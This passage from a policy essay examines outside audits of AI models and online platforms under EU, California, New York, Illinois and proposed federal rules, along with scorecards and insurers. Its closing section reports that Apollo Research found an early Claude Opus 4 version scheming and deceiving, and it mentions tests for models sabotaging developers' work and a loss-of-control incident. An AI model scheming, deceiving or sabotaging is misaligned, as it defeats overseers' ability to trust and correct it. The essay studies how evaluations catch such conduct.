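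The opinions on individual obligations are much more informative. They show, for example, that platforms had the most trouble promptly telling users about their decisions on reported content and how to appeal them. On this obligation, 43% of the reports were negative. Because every auditor has to answer the same questions, outsiders can also compare platforms on a narrow point, as DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* does for the labelling of influencers' advertisements.

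X's change of auditor is a reason for caution about the improvement between rounds. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than most, and X then replaced it with BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The audit opinions alone can't show whether X fixed its problems or found a more lenient auditor. The third round, for 2025–2026, will also be harder to compare with the first two because it adds a code of conduct on disinformation, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains.

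### Which lessons carry over to AI models

The most useful European idea is a public list of who must be audited. It allowed KPMG to name two platforms, Temu and XNXX, that had published no report by December 2025. Nobody could identify the New York employers that had failed to publish in the same way. A list of the leading AI developers would be short and easy to maintain, but a list of their models would be harder. A developer could decide that a model it uses only internally needs no audit, and outsiders might not know that the model existed. Any law on the most capable models would have to take that decision away from developers, or outsiders would be unable to tell who had failed to publish, as in New York.

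Old reports should also stay online at a permanent address, preferably in one public collection, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. Keeping AI audit reports online would cost little and would let readers check whether a developer had fixed what an earlier auditor criticised.

The problem with HireVue's press release could recur in system cards, where developers often summarise evaluators' work. Publishing the full report is not enough if most readers see only the developer's version. An evaluator could insist on writing the summary itself and stating the audit's scope in it. Apollo did something close to this for Claude Opus 4.6 when it co-wrote a summary stating that its tests were not evidence either way.

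The penalty for withholding a report also has to exceed the expected cost of publishing it. A maximum of $547,500 a year was apparently too low to make some employers publish when they were worried about lawsuits, and it would be trivial for a leading AI developer.

The impact ratio has no good equivalent for general-purpose models. It is a simple fraction with a legal definition, yet auditors calculated it inconsistently. In 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the most selected one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also left auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. AI evaluators have to make the same decisions about much vaguer properties, such as whether a model would sabotage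 its developer's work.

The platform audits had similar trouble with vague duties. The duty to assess and reduce risks to society received one of the highest numbers of "positive with comments" opinions, which KPMG attributes to the duty's broad and subjective wording. Auditors of several social media platforms reached no conclusion on it, partly because of ongoing investigations. This duty is the closest to what AI evaluators examine, so a law that required one overall verdict on a model's safety would probably get an uninformative answer. METR's practice of marking each of a developer's claims separately is more useful to readers.

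Full publication is also safer for a hiring audit than for an AI audit. Nobody can use an impact ratio to hurt people, but a complete record of biology tests might help someone make a weapon. The European arrangement suits AI better in this respect, because a regulator sees the complete report and the reasons for each redaction. But the public has to rely on the regulator to object when the reasons are poor.

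## How do governments, insurers and the public use assessment reports?

Audits of large online platforms go to European regulators, who can investigate and fine the companies. Most assessments of AI models have not gone to anyone with such powers, because developers arranged them voluntarily and could respond as they liked. Legislators have begun to change this, but most of their rules only require developers to describe any outside assessments they have, not to commission them. Illinois is the first US state to require audits of developers of the most capable models, starting in 2028.

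The table covers the main rules, including a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

| Rule | Is an outside assessment compulsory? | Who receives it | What the public sees | What can follow from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | For companies that sign, with two exceptions | The EU's AI Office | A summary in some cases | Demands from the European Commission, including withdrawal of the model; fines |
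| California SB 53, in force | No | – | The developer's own account | Up to $1 million per violation, if the developer broke the law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | No | The company that commissions it | A register of auditors | Use as evidence in a lawsuit |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | No | – | The developer's own account | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the developer broke the law |
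| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Yes, every year | State officials, with redactions | A summary and the redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the developer broke the law |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, a bill | Yes, every year; the largest developers also need a licensed verifier | The Commerce Department | A summary and the redacted report | Up to $1 million a day for violations; in an emergency, suspension of the model |

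### Europe, California and New York

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it binds the developers that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the AI Act covers. They must give the evaluators enough access, time and computing power, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and results without permission. A developer can skip the outside assessment if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. There are so few evaluators that developers could often use a failed search as an excuse.

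The developer reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must include outside evaluators' reports in its model report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, or explain why there was no outside assessment. It has to publish a summary of the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. The developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a bad result doesn't automatically block a release. But the Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

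California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third-party evaluations (McGuireWoods, 2025). They must also send the state's emergency office confidential reports on the risks of using their models internally. The law doesn't require an audit, so the developer writes the only public account of what its evaluators did, and nobody has to check it.

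In September 2026 California began to regulate AI auditors, but it still does not require developers to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes two laws. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law must register from 2029. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The registration requirement probably covers checks of whether a developer follows the framework that SB 53 makes it publish, but not most tests of what a model can do, so Apollo could continue testing for scheming without registering.

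The other law, SB 813, lets the state give selected auditors a higher status, as "independent verification organizations". If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit by one of these organizations is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an earlier version of the bill, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff could prove otherwise, which would have given developers a strong incentive to choose lenient auditors.

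The final wording gives companies less reason to commission an audit. It also gives some a reason to avoid one, because a plaintiff who obtained a critical report could use it to argue that the company knew about the danger. New York City employers faced a similar choice over their hiring tools, and some seem to have left unfavorable audits unpublished.

On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to consult national experts on stricter AI rules, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The proposals include requiring developers to host a designated verifier on site and to have their published safety documents verified. The recommendations were due by 16 November, but carrying them out would require changes to the law. California already requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have independent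 child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026).

New York's original RAISE Act required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes, but an amendment signed in March 2026 removed this requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal to months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

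The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* doesn't require anyone to commission an outside assessment, but developers must publish how much third-party evaluators were involved with a new model. The act also lets the attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, and an evaluator's report could be good evidence of a breach. Another State Senate bill would have state officials write rules for third-party verifiers.

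### Illinois and the federal bill

Illinois' audit requirement applies to companies that develop the most capable models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the act's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest.

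The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a "financial interest" in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would disqualify Faculty.

State officials may see no more of the report than the public does. The developer sends a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, and can still make the redactions the act permits if they ask for access to the report. The act also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one in some cases. The EU's platform rules are stronger on this point because regulators always get the complete audit.

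The Illinois act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so an audit that finds a violation gives the attorney general evidence for a penalty. An unfavorable audit doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model.

The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would do more. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and it was referred to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It was still a proposal in late November. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft of a related bill that would have put the director of CAISI in charge of licensing private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would give this job to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

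The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit, much like Illinois', from developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million. Those that spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion would also need a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety measures are good enough, as well as whether it follows them:

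1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the fixes are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes the verifier's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
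4. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and violations could bring fines of up to $10 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. No other law or bill in the table connects an outside report so directly to a decision about a model.

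The bill also requires the developer to describe and justify each redaction. The federal attorney general or a participating state's attorney general can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, but the verifier and the public can't. The bill exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests, so the public can't use such requests to see what was redacted.

The verifier would have trouble applying the bill's main test, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had an expected benefit of $5 billion and a catastrophe would cause a loss of $1 trillion, the model would pass with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, because the expected loss would be $1 billion. It would fail with a 1% chance, because the expected loss would be $10 billion. No current audit can reliably tell these two probabilities apart. METR's reviews of Anthropic's models,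 for example, used phrases such as "very low but not negligible".

The bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier could still lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems, though some might protect themselves by listing every conceivable problem.

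The bill could also end the only audit requirement that is already law, the one in Illinois. It would stop states from imposing new third-party auditing obligations on developers, and its sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, the Illinois audits might never take place.

### Should audits be compulsory?

Voluntary audits tend to miss the developers that most need auditing, because a company that expects a bad result can refuse. A legal requirement prevents this, and if everyone knows which companies it covers, people will notice when a report is missing.

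Supporters also argue that developers shouldn't judge their own work. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the industry couldn't be expected to "simply grade its own homework". Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that drug companies have to run clinical trials under rules set by a regulator. She writes that a system doesn't count as a safety system if it depends on which chief executive is in charge. The comparison with medicine is a better argument for compulsory evidence than for private auditors, since drug companies run their own trials and a government agency decides whether the results are good enough.

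BSA, a trade association for software companies, prefers tools such as impact assessments and internal risk management, which it says avoid the concerns that third-party audits raise. It welcomed amendments in August that removed state-developed safety standards from SB 813 and made clear that audits were voluntary. Its members have an interest in avoiding the cost of audits. But an internal assessment can't give outsiders a reason to believe the company, which is the main purpose of an audit.

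A better objection is that Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist for the dangers of AI. Another is that if several large developers all need an auditor by the same date, some may end up with firms that know how to check paperwork but not models.

Compulsory audits might also make developers promise less. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework will find it harder to fault the company for breaking a vague commitment than a precise one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached dangerous limits. No audit law caused this, but fines for breaking a framework would give developers another reason to weaken theirs. The FRONTIER Act handles this better than the Illinois law,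 because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

These are good reasons to design audits carefully and introduce them gradually, but not to leave them voluntary. But a requirement alone would achieve little. Gujarat's factories were also legally required to have audits, and letting them choose their own auditors was a weakness of that system. Both the Illinois law and the federal bill let AI developers do the same.

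### Testing by government institutes

The UK's AISI and the US's CAISI test models before release by agreement with the developers. Hatheway notes that in May 2026 CAISI announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The developer and the institute see the results. Neither institute can stop a release, so the developer decides how to respond to a bad result.

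The public learns more about the testing of some models than others. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. More often, readers learn about the tests only from a section of the developer's system card, and the institutes keep some of their findings private. CAISI tested GPT-5 for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. There is good reason to withhold details in these areas, but that reason doesn't explain withholding the fact that a test took place or whether its result worried the testers.

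An institute doesn't need the developer's permission to test and criticise models that anyone can download. In September 2025, for example, CAISI published a long and mostly unfavourable evaluation of models from China's DeepSeek. If CAISI published only on downloadable models, Americans would learn more from their government about Chinese AI than about the American products most of them use.

Hatheway doubts that CAISI is independent of the industry, partly because CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. AISI, another government institute, has published an account of its own failure to contain a hacking test, which shows that such institutes can be open about embarrassing facts.

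In August 2026 White House officials told a handful of technology companies that the administration would not publish its new framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, according to Semafor. The officials also said they planned a public event to promote the framework. People in the industry worried that companies outside the briefing would know too little about the framework to volunteer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

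The White House didn't answer Semafor's question about its reasons. It could reasonably keep test questions and classified intelligence secret. But companies and the public need to know what the reviewers examine, who sees the results and what happens if a model does badly, and publishing this wouldn't help an attacker much. Without this information, a developer could truthfully announce that the government had reviewed its model, and customers wouldn't know whether it was possible to fail the review.

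The US government can act against a model without an audit law. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its release. The department used its export control powers and cited national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. If an assessment prompted these decisions, the public has not seen it, so outsiders can't judge whether the decisions were justified.

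### Insurers and business customers

Miles Brundage expects private companies to demand audits even if governments don't. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he predicts that large businesses will require them before relying on a model for critical work. He also thinks insurers will require them before covering an AI developer, or a business that could come to a halt if its AI failed. The insurer or customer would then receive the report under a private contract, and the public might not see it. A bad result would mean a lost sale, a higher premium or a refusal of cover.

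There is little evidence that insurers or business customers require audits of the most capable models. The AI Underwriting Company helps fund Brundage's institute, which advocates audits. This shows some interest from the insurance business, but not that insurers refuse to cover companies that haven't been audited. Business customers commonly ask their software suppliers for SOC 2 reports, but these contain little information about whether a model would deceive its users or sabotage their work.

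California's new laws may increase demand for audits. Mondaq advises investors to check whether an AI company has had an audit, what the auditor found and whether the company fixed it. SB 813 gives insurers a similar reason to ask, because an audited company may do better in a lawsuit. But the state must let companies reuse suitable work from SOC 2 and ISO 42001 audits, after checking for gaps. If officials aren't strict about the gaps, a company could get some legal protection from an audit that hardly examined its models.

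Insurers also have less incentive than the public to prevent a catastrophe, because a policy limits what they pay. Suppose an audit would cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident from 1% to 0.8%. The expected saving is 0.002 × $5 billion = $10 million a year. But if the policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer saves only 0.002 × $100 million = $200,000 a year. That is less than the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the simplest audit on their scale, so the audit wouldn't be worth the insurer's money.

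Thousands of businesses may use the same developer's model. One good audit would help all their insurers, but each insurer would prefer that somebody else paid for it. The insurers could share the cost, or a large customer could make the developer pay. Private demand therefore seems more likely to produce audits of common, moderately expensive failures, such as leaked data or long outages, than of the rare disasters that METR and Apollo study.

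### What scorecards can verify

Most people will never read an audit report. They are more likely to see a grade. Some organisations produce these grades from public documents, without needing access to the companies.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index graded nine developers on 37 indicators. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

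Three indicators concern outside scrutiny: independent review of a company's safety tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment partly because it works with many outside testers. Rewarding this is sensible, but the company gets credit for having tests regardless of how well it does in them.

Some indicators give a company credit for things other than safety practices, such as answering the institute's own survey or endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. A low grade may therefore partly reflect a disagreement with the institute about policy.

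In its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has a narrower aim, Stanford CRFM gives a developer one point for each item of information it discloses and none if it answers that the information is proprietary. Anthropic got three of the first 18 points, which all concern training data. It earned one of the three for naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how website owners can opt out.

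The index gives developers points for openness, whatever the information reveals. One indicator covers how the workers who produce training data are paid and protected, and a developer can earn the point by admitting that it doesn't know. This is fair for a measure of transparency, but it means that a high score isn't a sign of good conduct.

Both scorecards can show whether a document exists, whether it covers a topic and how it has changed since the last edition. Their surveys can also reveal new facts. For the institute's 2025 edition, OpenAI disclosed that outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished only after the company was already using the model widely internally. System cards don't have to include this information, which matters to anyone worried about internal deployment.

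Neither scorecard can verify the answers. A company could score well by publishing an excellent framework that it ignores or describing a thorough test that it never ran, while a company that keeps its careful practices private would score badly. Only someone with access to the company's records can tell these cases apart, so a scorecard is most useful for showing which companies have had an audit and what they haven't disclosed.

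### Has a report ever stopped a release?

The closest case is from May 2025, when Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against using that version, even inside the company. Anthropic released a later version, in which it believed the problem was largely fixed. It hasn't disclosed whether Apollo's advice delayed the launch. Anthropic had also seen similar behaviour in its own tests, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo.

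Outside reports have more often led to smaller changes. Anthropic corrected its risk reports in response to METR's reviews, and OpenAI told outside testers that it had fixed the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards. Both developers were free to ignore the advice.

Rules that changed because of a report are harder to find. Newsom's order followed the attack on Hugging Face and proposes, among other things, counting such losses of control as critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack had not triggered SB 53's reporting requirement, because the law defines these incidents too narrowly. METR's investigation helped people understand the attack much better, but the attack alone might have prompted the order. The FRONTIER Act already has a wider definition, which includes any loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. After such an incident,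 the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of one of the largest developers.

No regulator is publicly known to have penalised a developer of these models because of an outside evaluator's report. The closest case is Senator Hawley's investigation of OpenAI. He cited METR's findings when he opened it, but a senator can't fine a company. New York's attorney general will be able to seek penalties starting in January 2027, and the first compulsory audits in Illinois are due a year later.
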